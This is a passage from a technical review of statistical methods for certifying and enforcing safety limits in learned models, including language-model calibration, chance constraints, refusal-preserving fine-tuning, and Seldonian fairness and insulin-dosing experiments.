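With fresh data for each attempt, the developer can study the failures in detail. But the 64% calculation already assumed independent tests, so fresh data alone do not solve the first problem, and the attempts still have to share δ. *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* (2026) gives each saved version its own share, with equal shares if the number of checks has a fixed maximum, or larger shares for later versions if they are likely to be better. With no maximum, attempt m can get a share of δ/(m(m + 1)), because these shares (δ/2, δ/6, δ/12 and so on) never add up to more than δ.

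Sequential tests reduce the data needed for each attempt. *Conformal Calibration* (2025) explains them with a roulette wheel: a gambler who keeps winning has evidence that the wheel is unfair. Here the gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that each new case will be harmless. The money grows by 5% after a harmless case and shrinks by 45% after a harmful one. At a true harm rate of 10%, the average factor is

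0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1

so the money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The setting passes if the money gets there. With a true harm rate of 5%, this typically takes about 180 cases.

The developer can check after every case, drop poor settings early, or keep collecting data when the result is unclear. Farzaneh and Simeone describe a version of Learn then Test built on such bets. If the model is retrained, the betting has to start again from 1 unit, and the new model needs its own share of δ.

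### Choosing among 24 language-model configurations

*StepCOPS* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) used corrected tests to choose which language model to deploy. Six models, two system prompts and two randomness settings were combined into 24 configurations. A jury of three other language models scored each answer from 0 to 100 on tasks covering safety, toxicity and factual accuracy. The aim was to find a configuration with a high floor, meaning a score that at most 10% of its answers fall below.

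The experiment used 4,000 prompts to propose a floor for each of 24 configurations, tested the floors on 2,500 fresh prompts with Holm's procedure, and deployed the configuration with the highest floor that passed. Over 500 trials, the floor was valid for the chosen configuration 96.4% of the time, against a guarantee of 95%. Holm's procedure passed an average of 10.8 floors per trial, compared with 7.4 for Bonferroni, and passed no floors in 2.4% of trials, compared with 5.6% for Bonferroni.

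The configuration with the best average score, 82.4, ranked 18th by certified floor, at 49.6. Choosing by certified floor instead lowered the average score by 3.8 points and raised the floor to 65.1. However, the guarantee covers the jury's scores, and Shihab and colleagues stress that it does not establish safety for human users.

### Calibrating a constrained policy

Lagrangian training aims directly at the limit, so its output will usually fail a test. A developer can instead train several versions against tighter limits and test them from the strictest to the loosest. With 1,000 cases, a limit of 10% and true harm rates that match the training limits, each version's chance of passing its own exact binomial test is:

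| Training limit | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 7% | 96% |
| 8% | 70% |
| 9% | 27% |
| 10% | 5% |

For sequential tasks, a case is a whole episode, which the developer can run in a simulator or reweight from old records.

*Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (Si, Jang and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of adding calibration to a policy trained with CPO, the alternative to Lagrangian methods described earlier. For each question, the policy accepts the answer of a cheap language model or an expensive one, or starts another round. It should spend as little as possible while finding the correct answer to at least 90% of the questions that some sequence of choices would get right.

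On HotpotQA, a set of multi-step reasoning questions, the trained policy reached only 83.2%. Si and colleagues used 200 held-out questions to calibrate a threshold that lets the policy return several answers when it is unsure. This raised the figure to 90.5%, but the cost of the 200 test questions rose from 4.7 to 7.8 cents, and the policy returned an average of 2.2 answers per question. The guarantee is also conformal, so it holds on average over calibration sets.

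Calibration can also set how far a new policy may depart from a trusted safe policy. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) caps the probability of each action at β times its probability under the safe policy, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. In the two-action example, suppose the safe policy takes the risky action 10% of the time and the new one takes it 60% of the time. With β = 2, the cap lowers the risky action's probability to 20% and leaves the safe action's at 40%, so after rescaling the policy takes the risky action a third of the time. With β = 4/3, it takes the risky action 25% of the time, which is exactly the limit.

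The method starts with a small β and raises it as long as the safe policy's reweighted records, plus an allowance for the worst case, stay within the limit. The developer needs both policies' action probabilities but no access to the training process. Prinster and colleagues tested it on a small language model that proposed sequences in a synthetic version of molecular design. Without the cap, the share of infeasible proposals soon exceeded 80%. The cap kept it under control, and moderate limits, above 60%, slightly improved the search because fewer evaluations were wasted. The guarantee again holds on average, and it assumes exact weights, which the experiments had to approximate.

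### What calibration cannot repair

Calibration needs no retraining, so a user can change the limit later and choose a new setting with suitable data. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) calibrates a switch between language models accessed only through an online interface. But calibration can only select from the available settings, and if the model is poor, every setting that meets the limit may be nearly useless.

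*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives a lower bound on how often a model must refuse. If it would be wrong on a share μ of all questions, and at most a share d of its answers may be wrong, it must refuse at least

(μ − d) / (1 − d)

of the questions. A model that is wrong 40% of the time must refuse a third of them to meet a limit of 10%, even if its confidence scores separate right from wrong answers perfectly.

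Real scores are less precise, so models have to refuse more tasks. *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2026) calibrated two scores for the same code-writing model with a risk limit of 20%. Both kept the risk within that limit, but the model had to refuse over 80% of tasks with a standard uncertainty score, compared with 30% with the paper's own score.

Researchers disagree about whether training should prepare the model for calibration. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) supports keeping training and calibration separate. It compares training for accuracy and then choosing a threshold with three methods that teach the model to refuse, using three language models and three sets of factual questions. At the same share of questions answered, the first approach had an average risk 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower than the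 other three.

Si and colleagues found the opposite in their task. Adjusting the threshold during training cut the cost from 7.8 cents to 6.6 on HotpotQA, and from 22.3 cents to 7.9 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They explain that ordinary CPO training often makes a policy extremely confident in single actions, and such a policy is hard to calibrate afterwards. They still calibrated the finished policy on held-out data, because the guarantee for the threshold learned in training holds only if the policy converges.

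## The case for limiting how often harm occurs instead of its average

The Lagrangian methods and many of the certified methods described so far limit the average cost. Suppose one policy has a cost of 1 in every episode, and another has a cost of 100 in 1% of episodes and no cost otherwise. Both have an average cost of 1. If a cost of 1 is a scratch on a robot's casing and 100 is a collision with a person, few users would call the two policies equally safe.

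A Lagrangian method subtracts the same average penalty, λ per episode, from both policies. Testing the average on held-out data doesn't solve this problem. With 1,000 episodes and a limit of 2, the t-test's upper bound on the average is 1 for the steady policy and typically about 1.5 for the other, so both pass. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an average limit even permits a violation in every episode, as long as the total stays small enough.

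A *chance constraint* limits how often the cost C exceeds a harm threshold τ:

P(C > τ) ≤ α

With τ = 10 and α = 0.5%, the steady policy is acceptable and the other policy is not. The choice of threshold matters, because with τ = 0.5 the steady policy would exceed it in every episode and the other policy in only 1% of episodes. The share α refers to outcomes of one fixed model, unlike δ, which refers to the data sets an algorithm might receive.

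### How far an average limit controls frequency

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove in *Beyond Average Safety* that a limit on average cost can still allow costs well above it. For any average limit μ, threshold τ above μ, and probability α with ατ < μ, there is a non-negative cost that averages at most μ but exceeds τ with probability α. The proof uses a cost that is slightly more than τ with probability α and zero otherwise. With μ = 1 and τ = 10, for example, almost 10% of outcomes can have a cost more than ten times the average limit.

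An average limit does give some control over frequency. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative cost that averages μ exceeds τ with probability at most μ/τ. A user who wants at most a share α of episodes to exceed τ can set the average limit to ατ, but this is very strict. With this method, ensuring that at most 1% of episodes cost more than 10 requires a limit of 0.1, which rules out the steady policy even though it never costs more than 1.

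Markov's inequality also fails if costs can be negative, such as when they measure change from an older model. If 40% of cases get worse by 1 and 60% improve by 1, the average change is −0.2, so the average shows an improvement.

### Chance constraints on whole episodes

In sequential tasks, the harmful event is usually leaving a safe region at any point in the episode. Limiting the average share of unsafe steps to α can still allow this in every episode. For example, an agent that leaves the region for one step in every 100-step episode is safe 99% of the time. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) therefore tightens the average constraint by a margin.

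Chen and colleagues tighten the limit on the average number of unsafe steps per episode to α. This guarantees that at most a fraction α of episodes are unsafe, because every unsafe episode contains at least one unsafe step. But the limit can be much too strict. A policy that leaves the safe region in 1% of episodes and stays out for 50 steps each time meets a chance constraint of 1%, yet it averages 0.5 unsafe steps per episode, 50 times the tightened limit.

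The tightening provably lowers the best achievable reward by at most about λα, where λ is the multiplier for the tightened constraint. With λ = 20 and α = 1%, the reduction is at most about 0.2. However, λ depends on α and can be large when the constraint is hard to meet.

Another option is to record in the state whether the agent has already left the safe region, and to assign a cost of 1 only the first time it leaves. The expected total cost then equals the probability of an unsafe episode, so ordinary CMDP methods apply.

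*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) also bounds violations during training. Each update moves the policy as close as possible to the direction that most improves reward, subject to keeping the estimated constraint within its limit. If the first policy is acceptable, then with high probability every later policy exceeds the limit by at most a small amount, which depends on the bias and sampling error of the estimates. Tightening the limit by that amount removes the violation.

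The theorem requires a lot of data because the number of episodes per update grows with the number of policy parameters. For a policy with 100,000 parameters, 1,000 updates and a total failure probability of 5%, limiting the sampling error to 0.01 takes about 46 billion episodes per update if no component of a gradient estimate exceeds 1. Mestres and colleagues trained policies in simulation and ran them without further training on a humanoid robot and a small drone. Both navigated without collisions, but the researchers acknowledge that these experiments did not meet all the theorem's assumptions.

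### Capping the share of safety examples that get worse

Fine-tuning a language model on new data can weaken its refusals of harmful requests. Entesari and Fazlyab limit this damage with a set of safety examples, each a prompt with a safe response. For the i-th example, Δᵢ is the fall in the log-probability of the safe response since fine-tuning began. They require that Δᵢ exceed τ for at most a share α of the examples. In their main experiments α is 5% and τ is 0.1, a fall of about 10% in the response's probability.

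Training by gradients can't use this share directly, because it stays constant until an example crosses the threshold and then jumps. They replace it with a continuous upper bound and require

(1/n) Σᵢ max(0, 1 + β(Δᵢ − τ)) ≤ α

An example at the threshold counts as 1, and examples beyond it count as more than 1, so the sum is never less than the number of violations.

With β = 10, as in the main experiments, the expression for each example simplifies to 10 · max(0, Δᵢ). The 5% cap then limits the average worsening to 0.005, with improvements counted as zero. This equals the limit ατ that follows from Markov's inequality. The method as tested therefore still limits an average, but gains on some examples can't offset losses on others.

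The method enforces this limit by correcting each training step:

1. Compute the ordinary fine-tuning update.
2. Use the gradient of the constraint to predict whether the update would break the limit.
3. If so, subtract the smallest multiple of that gradient that brings the prediction back to the limit.

The multiple serves as a Lagrange multiplier, but the method recomputes it at every step instead of accumulating past violations. In theory, training stays within the limit if the constraint and its gradient are exact. In practice, the method estimates both from ten safety examples at each step, and Entesari and Fazlyab note that sampling noise can then cause violations.

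They tested the method on Qwen-3.5-4B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model first trained on 5,000 safe responses and then on 1,000 task examples, half of which they had replaced with harmful prompts and responses. The tasks were sentiment classification, news classification and school mathematics. A classifier then judged the models' responses to 700 held-out harmful prompts. The results for mathematics, averaged over three runs for the fine-tuned models, show the tradeoff most clearly:

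| Model | Harmful responses before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | With the constraint | Maths accuracy, ordinary | Maths accuracy, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 35.0% | 63.7% | 36.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 54.6% | 68.1% | 54.8% | 30.0% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.6% | 89.4% | 79.4% | 35.5% | 26.8% |

The constraint kept harm close to its starting level on all three models, but accuracy fell sharply on the smallest. On the two classification tasks, accuracy fell by at most about five percentage points. The constraint also continued to limit harm as the share of harmful training data grew. On sentiment classification with the smallest model, raising that share from 5% to 50% increased harmful responses from 31.1% to 34.0% with the constraint, and from 42.5% to 54.6% with ordinary fine-tuning.

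Because the constraint is relative to the starting model, it preserves that model's faults. The Llama model gave harmful responses to nearly four in five harmful prompts both before and after fine-tuning. Before the initial safety training, the rate was lower, at 55.3%.

These experiments provide little evidence that limiting frequency works better than limiting an average. The main comparison includes seven other defences but no method with an ordinary average constraint. In another test, on sentiment classification, the share of harmful responses stayed between 30% and 32% as α varied between 1% and 20%, with no clear trend.

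The cap also applies only to the 5,000 safety examples used in training and comes with no confidence guarantee for new ones. A developer could get one by counting how many fresh examples cross the threshold. An exact binomial test would support the 5% cap at 95% confidence if at most 38 of 1,000 fresh examples crossed it.

### Comparing whole cost distributions

A constraint at a single threshold does not control how costs are distributed above or below it. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) instead compares a model's whole cost distribution with that of a reference model. Its method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), aims for *first-order stochastic dominance*, meaning that at every threshold, the new model's cost should exceed the threshold no more often than the reference model's does. This amounts to a chance constraint at every threshold,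 with the reference model's frequencies as the limits. Neither of the two policies at the start of this section dominates the other in this sense.

RAD samples responses from both models, sorts their costs and compares costs of equal rank. It averages the gaps in the new model's favour, counting the others as zero, and requires the average to be at least κ:

∫₀¹ max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q)) dq ≥ κ

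Here Q(q) is the cost that a share q of responses do not exceed. Dual ascent adjusts a multiplier on this constraint, so RAD is itself a Lagrangian method. The gradients come from a smoothed version of the pairing, based on optimal transport. The user can also weight some ranks more than others, for example by counting only the worst 10% of responses.

The constraint counts improvements over the reference model but ignores deterioration. Suppose every response from the reference model costs 20, while the new model's responses cost 0 in 99% of cases and 5,000 in the other 1%. The gaps in the new model's favour average 19.8, well above the κ of 10 used in the experiments, although its average cost is 50. Counting only the worst 10% of responses would still give a value of 18. Chittepu and colleagues note that their measure doesn't certify dominance and guarantees lower risk only if the unfavourable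 gaps vanish. They expect these gaps to shrink towards zero during training.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B using RAD with several weightings and compared the results with Safe RLHF, which limits expected cost. According to the cost model that guided training, which also scored the responses, 93% of Safe RLHF's responses were safe, compared with 97% for RAD focused on the worst 10% and about 94–96% for four weightings that rise gradually towards the tail. Two other RAD weightings did worse than Safe RLHF, with 92% for equal weighting and 88% for a focus on a single rank.

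The version focused on the worst 10% had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost in the tail, which is the method's intended tradeoff. The reward model also scored it as less helpful. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts outside the training data, GPT-4o-mini rated this version less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.6% of prompts and more harmful on 24.9%, with ties on the rest. A version with exponential weighting did better. It was rated less harmful on 28.0% of prompts and more harmful on 19.9%, and it was about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

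### A limit for every example

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, object that chance constraints ignore severity, so an example among the permitted violations can become arbitrarily bad while the constraint still holds. They give each training example its own limit and Lagrange multiplier, and the multiplier rises for as long as the example exceeds its limit. An ordinary average constraint has one multiplier for all examples, so easy examples can offset hard ones.

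Some examples may be mislabelled or have limits that are impossible to meet. A relaxed version of the method therefore raises the limit for example i by uᵢ and adds a penalty of βuᵢ² to the objective. The best choice is uᵢ = λᵢ/(2β), where λᵢ is the example's multiplier, so examples with larger multipliers get larger increases. With β = 10, a multiplier of 4 raises the limit by 0.2.

The next table compares the test performance of the unrelaxed method and an average constraint. The tail is the average constraint loss among the worst 5% of examples. Lower values are better throughout.

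| Task | Tail, average limit | Tail, limit per example | Objective, average limit | Objective, limit per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking search results | 120 | 2.4 | 42 | 8.2 |
| Deciding when to call a tool | 18 | 9.4 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Limiting harm on each example instead of on average improved the worst examples in all three tasks and the main objective in two. In the ranking task, tightening the average limit left the worst examples about as bad. In the refusal task, a seven-billion-parameter Llama model trained with individual limits refused every held-out harmful prompt, and its score for following ordinary instructions fell by 5%. Reaching the same refusal rate with an average limit lowered that score by 9%.

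This evidence is more direct than that from the other two studies because the comparison changes the type of constraint. The models are still small, and Hounie and colleagues leave finite-sample guarantees for future work.

### Two independent choices

None of these three fine-tuning methods tests its result before release, but limiting frequency doesn't prevent such a test. Since a frequency is the average of a 0-or-1 cost, a Seldonian user can define

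g(θ) = P(C > τ) − α

and run the usual safety test. The documentation from Seldonian ML lists fairness constraints that already have this form. One requires the shares of men and women with a positive prediction to differ by at most 0.2, and another limits differences in error rates.

Frequencies can also be much easier to certify than averages when rare costs may be very large. Suppose costs can reach 10,000 and the model's average cost is 1 below the limit. Hoeffding's inequality needs about 150 million samples to shrink its margin to 1. If a frequency is one percentage point below its limit, the inequality needs only the 15,000 samples calculated earlier, however large the costs can be.

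For policies that have already finished training, *CORE-RL* (2026) certifies the failure rate with exact binomial bounds. The choice between average and frequency is therefore separate from the choice between enforcing a limit in training and certifying it:

| | Enforced during training | Certified with stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | Lagrangian methods, CPO, Safe RLHF | Seldonian insulin dosing; CMDP algorithms with strict feasibility; Vignola and colleagues |
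| Frequency or tail of harm | Chen and colleagues; Entesari and Fazlyab; RAD; Hounie and colleagues | Seldonian algorithms with g built from rates; Learn then Test for wrong answers; StepCOPS; *CORE-RL*; Mestres and colleagues, in theory |

Developers can combine methods from different cells. For example, they might train with individual limits to reduce severe failures, then use fresh data to certify how often the remaining failures occur.

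### The price of certifying rare harm

The sample sizes in the earlier tumour example follow from a simple formula. If the true harm rate is p, the chance of seeing no harm in m independent trials is (1 − p)ᵐ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

p ≈ ln(20)/m ≈ 3/m

This is the *rule of three*. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require it for estimating the risk of side effects that never appeared in a trial. A single harmful outcome increases the number of trials considerably:

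| Limit on the harm rate | Trials needed with no harm | With one harm | With two harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

Looser limits take fewer episodes to certify. *CORE-RL* needs about 45 episodes without a failure to certify a failure rate of at most 5% at 90% confidence for a simulated walking robot. One failure would raise the number of episodes needed to 77.

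These are the smallest samples that could support the claim. If the limit is 1 harmful outcome in 10,000 trials, a model that causes harm at half that rate has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without harm. The developer would need around 194,000 trials, and a test that allows up to 12 harmful outcomes, to give that model about an 80% chance of passing.

Existing safety benchmarks for language models are far smaller. AdvBench, for example, has 520 prompts. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a clean result on AdvBench supports an upper bound of about 1 in 174 on the rate of harm. A model that causes harm once in 1,000 prompts would still have a 59% chance of a clean result.

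Related prompts provide less information than independent ones. If a benchmark contains groups of 25 similar prompts whose results have a correlation of 0.1 within each group, its effective sample size is about 29% of its actual size. By this approximation, 30,000 such prompts provide about as much information as 8,800 independent ones.

Enforcing a limit on rare harms during training doesn't avoid the problem. A harm that affects 1 in 10,000 cases has about a 61% chance of not appearing in 5,000 training examples, and the optimiser then has no examples of it to correct.

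Formal proof can reduce the number of runs needed to certify a limit on failures. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) considers a limit of one failure in a billion runs, which would take three billion clean runs to certify by sampling alone. If a proof covers all inputs except a share w, weighted by how often they occur, testing can concentrate on that share, and the number of runs needed is multiplied by w. If w is one in a thousand, about three million runs would be enough.

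For language models, Kaur recommends searching for harm instead of only sampling prompts. Suppose a red-team campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign is then as strong evidence that a model is acceptable as about 4,400 harm-free benchmark responses are that its harm rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. But a failed campaign does not precisely measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use, and the developer has to estimate both success rates, starting with tests on a model known to be unsafe.

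## Violations and lost performance when data are scarce

A model trained exactly to its limit can be expected to exceed that limit on new data about half the time. A held-out test should catch most such models, but it will sometimes return no model. Two papers have measured both violations and performance on small data sets. Thomas and colleagues predicted students' grades and simulated insulin dosing. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) used grid worlds and hospital records. Philip Thomas, who helped to develop the Seldonian framework, is an author of both papers.

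### Predicting grades under five definitions of fairness

The grade data cover 43,303 students in Brazil. From nine entrance exam scores, a classifier had to predict whether a student's grade point average would reach 3.0, without treating men and women too differently. Thomas and colleagues repeated the test with five definitions of "too differently":

| Definition | What must be similar for men and women | Tolerance |
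|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Share predicted to do well | Lower share at least 80% of the higher |
| Demographic parity | Share predicted to do well | Gap of 0.15 |
| Equal opportunity | Share of strong students predicted to be weak | Gap of 0.2 |
| Predictive equality | Share of weak students predicted to be strong | Gap of 0.2 |
| Equalized odds | Both of these error rates | 0.35 |

The experiment included 250 trials for each size of training set, with δ = 0.05. Each trial drew a new training set and measured fairness on a larger sample of the remaining students. The experiment compared the Seldonian algorithms with standard linear classifiers, which ignore fairness, and with two methods designed to enforce it, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints. Fairlearn is a Lagrangian method because it adjusts a penalty on each fairness violation during training. Fairness Constraints limits the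 covariance between gender and prediction, which is easier to optimise than disparate impact itself.

The results are plotted as curves, without a table of values. The Seldonian algorithms had failure rates below 5% for all five definitions and all data sizes. The standard classifiers were usually unfair at every size. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints always returned a classifier, and each broke the limit for some definitions and sizes.

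Some of these failures do not count against constrained optimisation, because Fairlearn's code could enforce only demographic parity and equalized odds. For the other three definitions, Thomas and colleagues had it enforce equalized odds instead, with tolerances of 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0, the last of which allows any gap. Both methods also often returned unfair classifiers on small data sets for the definitions they were designed to enforce, and these failures are more telling.

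Sampling noise alone can explain this. With 50 men and 50 women, the measured gap in positive predictions has a standard error of about 0.10, so a classifier that just meets the limit of 0.15 in training could easily have a true gap of 0.25. With 10,000 students, the standard error is 0.01.

The same noise determines how much data certification requires and how much performance is lost. The Seldonian classifiers compute a separate confidence interval for each group, and for demographic parity the two margins together must not exceed 0.15. Suppose a classifier shows no gap and 80% of the data go to the test. By a rough calculation, the version with Hoeffding's inequality still needs about 1,000 students to pass, and the t-test version about 560. Below its threshold, each version cannot return a classifier. Thomas and colleagues write in the main paper that accuracy did not suffer significantly,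 but in their supplement they acknowledge low accuracy and low return rates in some cases. With enough data, the Seldonian algorithms consistently returned classifiers about as accurate as the best alternatives.

They also predicted the grade average itself, with a limit of 0.05 on the gap between the average errors for men and women. Three standard methods had gaps of 0.27 or 0.28 grade points. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm had a gap of 0.03, with slightly less accurate predictions. A fixed penalty with a weight of 0.1 left a gap of 0.26, while a weight of 1.0 reduced it to 0.04, which also meets the limit. This part of the experiment can't measure failure rates because its 43,303 training sets each left out only one student, so they were almost identical.

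### Insulin doses from a few months of records

The insulin experiment used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials. One simulated adult ate three meals a day at random times, and the algorithms received between 5 days and a year of records. They could choose among 27 ranges for the bolus calculator's two settings, each covering a quarter of the original range. Thomas and colleagues ran 200 trials for each amount of data.

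The baseline was the same algorithm without the safety constraint. It picked the range with the highest estimated reward, and the reward penalised low blood sugar twice as heavily as high blood sugar.

With little data, the uncertified comparator often chose a range that made low blood sugar more common. By about 75 days, this happened in at most 5% of trials. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm never chose such a range. It began to return new ranges after about a month of records, returned them frequently from about 75 days, and always returned them by about 180 days. So in this experiment, the certified algorithm became useful at about the point where the comparator became reliable, and the patient lost little by waiting.

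No failures in 200 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 1.5%, which is still far below the permitted 5%. The algorithm is this conservative because it computes 28 confidence bounds, one for each candidate and one for the old rule, and allows each an error probability of only 0.05/28. Each margin is therefore about 1.8 times as wide as for a single test at 5%, and narrowing it to the single-test width takes about three times as much data. A candidate's bound must also clear the bound for the old rule, so uncertainty about either one makes the candidate harder to accept.

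The experiment provides only limited evidence about Lagrangian methods, because the comparator was not one. It used a fixed penalty for low blood sugar and was not given the limit. A CMDP method would have looked for the best range whose estimated low blood sugar was no worse than before. It could still have failed because of noise, but probably less often. Like the hiring example, the experiment is mainly evidence against fixed penalties.

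The task was also easy because higher reward went with greater safety. For this patient, every range that increased the reward also raised the time spent with high blood sugar, so the gains came from fewer lows. An optimiser with enough data would therefore meet the constraint even if the constraint were not given to it. If the best model were right at the limit, more data would not have helped the comparator meet the constraint in this way.

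In a variant of the experiment, Thomas and colleagues changed the constraint so that time with high blood sugar must not increase. All 27 ranges then either broke the limit or lowered the reward. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm returned "no solution found" in all 32 trials, while the comparator still increased high blood sugar after a year of records. A Lagrangian method would have been an informative addition because, unlike the comparator, it would have accounted for the limit.

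### Staying near the old policy where data are thin

Satija and colleagues study policies that make many decisions in a row, where importance sampling becomes very noisy. They build on safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), where the baseline is the policy that produced the data. SPIBB uses the data to estimate a model of the environment, then looks for the best policy in that model. According to *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019), the new policy must copy the baseline's action probabilities for any state-action pair that appears too few times in the data.

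A softer version, which Satija and colleagues use, allows small changes everywhere. In each state x, the new policy π must satisfy

Σₐ e(x, a) · |π(a | x) − π_b(a | x)| ≤ ε

where π_b is the baseline and e(x, a) is an upper bound on the model's error for action a. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. For a grid with 100 squares and four moves, their formula gives about 12.5/√n at 90% confidence. With ε = 0.1 and five samples of each action, the policy can move less than one percentage point of probability from one action to another. With 1,000 samples it can move about 13 points.

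*Multi-Objective SPIBB* adds a rule for problems with several rewards. Under the estimated model, the new policy must perform at least as well as the baseline on each reward in every state. The user sets weights to choose which rewards to maximise. Poorly chosen weights may lead to a disappointing policy, but it should not do worse than the baseline on one reward in order to gain on another.

Satija and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy falls short of the baseline by at most

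ε · v_max / (1 − γ)

on each reward, where v_max is the largest possible value of a policy. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the permitted shortfall is 10 times v_max. Two policies can never differ by more than twice v_max, so this bound guarantees nothing. It starts to say something only when ε is below 0.02.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), which introduced the soft version, states that its algorithms meet the conditions of the safety theorem if they perform only one round of policy improvement. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, show that these algorithms are not provably safe as claimed. They repair the proof by modifying the algorithms, but find that the bounds become useful only with huge amounts of data. Satija and colleagues take their guarantee from the original theorem, so that guarantee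 is doubtful too, and the main evidence for their method is its measured failure rates.

They also run the held-out test from *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, which mixes a candidate with the baseline. Their version tries ten mixing proportions on the same test data without correcting for multiple tests, so the stated guarantee does not strictly follow. But the mixtures are similar, so the true failure probability is probably much closer to δ than to 10δ.

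### One hundred random grid worlds

In a simulated grid world, the experimenter can compute exactly how good each policy is. Satija and colleagues generated 100 grids of 10 by 10 squares, in which each square had a 30% chance of being a pit. An agent had to cross from one corner to the opposite one in at most 200 steps. It lost one point on one reward for each step it took, and one point on a separate reward for each step it spent in a pit.

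The baseline policies mixed the best acceptable policy with random moves, in four proportions from nearly random to nearly optimal. The algorithms received 10, 50, 500 or 2,000 trajectories and were run with three sets of weights on the two rewards. There were 1,200 runs for each amount of data. A run counted as a failure if the new policy was worse than the baseline on either reward, and δ was 0.1.

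A learner that maximised the weighted sum of rewards had a high failure rate regardless of how much data it received. Requiring the policy's estimated performance to be no worse than the baseline's on each reward helped, but the failure rate remained high with few trajectories because the estimates were poor. SPIBB with a suitable ε and the held-out test each kept the failure rate below 10% at every data size. SPIBB failed more often with ε = 1.0 than with ε = 0.1.

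Both methods stayed close to the baseline when data were scarce and improved on it more as data accumulated. When ε was tuned on one grid and applied to all 100, SPIBB improved on the baseline more than the held-out test did with the same amount of data. This supports the complaint that testing wastes data, although it compares two cautious methods. The pattern was similar in a smaller experiment with up to 16 kinds of pit. With more kinds, both methods became so conservative that they could do no better than keep the baseline.

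### A Lagrangian method on the same grids

The grid-world experiments also included a direct comparison with a Lagrangian method, from *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019). The method is a form of dual ascent that learns from a fixed dataset, without trying out any of its policies. It uses the same data to train each policy and to estimate its cost, and it returns a mixture of all the policies learned. Le and colleagues modelled it on the approach behind Fairlearn, and it has its own high-probability bound on how far the mixture can exceed each limit.

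This bound depends on a coefficient β, assumed to be finite, that compares how often any sequence of policies could reach a state and action with how often the records do. Satija and colleagues object that nobody can estimate β in practice and that it may be enormous. Even if the records had ideal coverage, the bound would multiply the estimation error by about 1,000 when γ = 0.99.

The printed bound also contains a term that is never less than twice the largest one-step cost, however high the user sets the cap on the multipliers. This may be a misprint, since Le and colleagues write that the constraints will approximately hold if the cap is large enough.

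The method did well in their own experiments. One used FrozenLake, an 8-by-8 grid with holes in the ice, and 5,000 trajectories from a policy that often moved at random. The limit on the chance of falling into a hole was 10%, about three quarters of that policy's rate. The learned policy always met the limit, and it reached the goal as reliably as a learner that had trained in the environment without any constraint. But falling into a hole ends the episode, so avoiding holes again improves both reward and safety. In a car-racing game with about 1,500 trajectories and two constraints, the algorithm broke the limit on braking in its first few rounds and then met both constraints.

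Satija and colleagues ran the published code on their random grids, and the method failed often, particularly with few trajectories. They tried seven learning rates, along with several caps on the multipliers and numbers of rounds, but no combination gave a low failure rate when data were scarce. The duality gap had closed, so the optimisation had solved the estimated problem, and the failures came from errors in the estimates.

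They attribute the failures to poor coverage, but a simpler explanation is that the data sets were too small. Ten trajectories contain at most 2,000 steps, spread over 400 combinations of square and move. That leaves at most five samples for each on average, too few for any method to estimate a policy's cost without a margin. β, by contrast, depends on the policy that collected the data and does not grow when the data set shrinks. In these grids every baseline moved at random at least a tenth of the time, so each action had some chance of appearing.

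Several features of the comparison favoured the certified methods. They could keep the baseline policy, which never counts as a failure, whereas the Lagrangian method had to return a new one. Reaching the goal more slowly also counted as a failure, so some of the Lagrangian method's failures may have had nothing to do with pits. Satija and colleagues list the settings they tried but not the limits they gave the Lagrangian method, which had no safety margin. They did plot improvement beside failure, so readers can see how much performance was lost to caution. The result is good evidence that a Lagrangian method is unsafe with only a handful of trajectories if it isn't adjusted for sampling error. It doesn't show how the same method would do with a tighter limit and the option of keeping the baseline.

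### What the sepsis records can show

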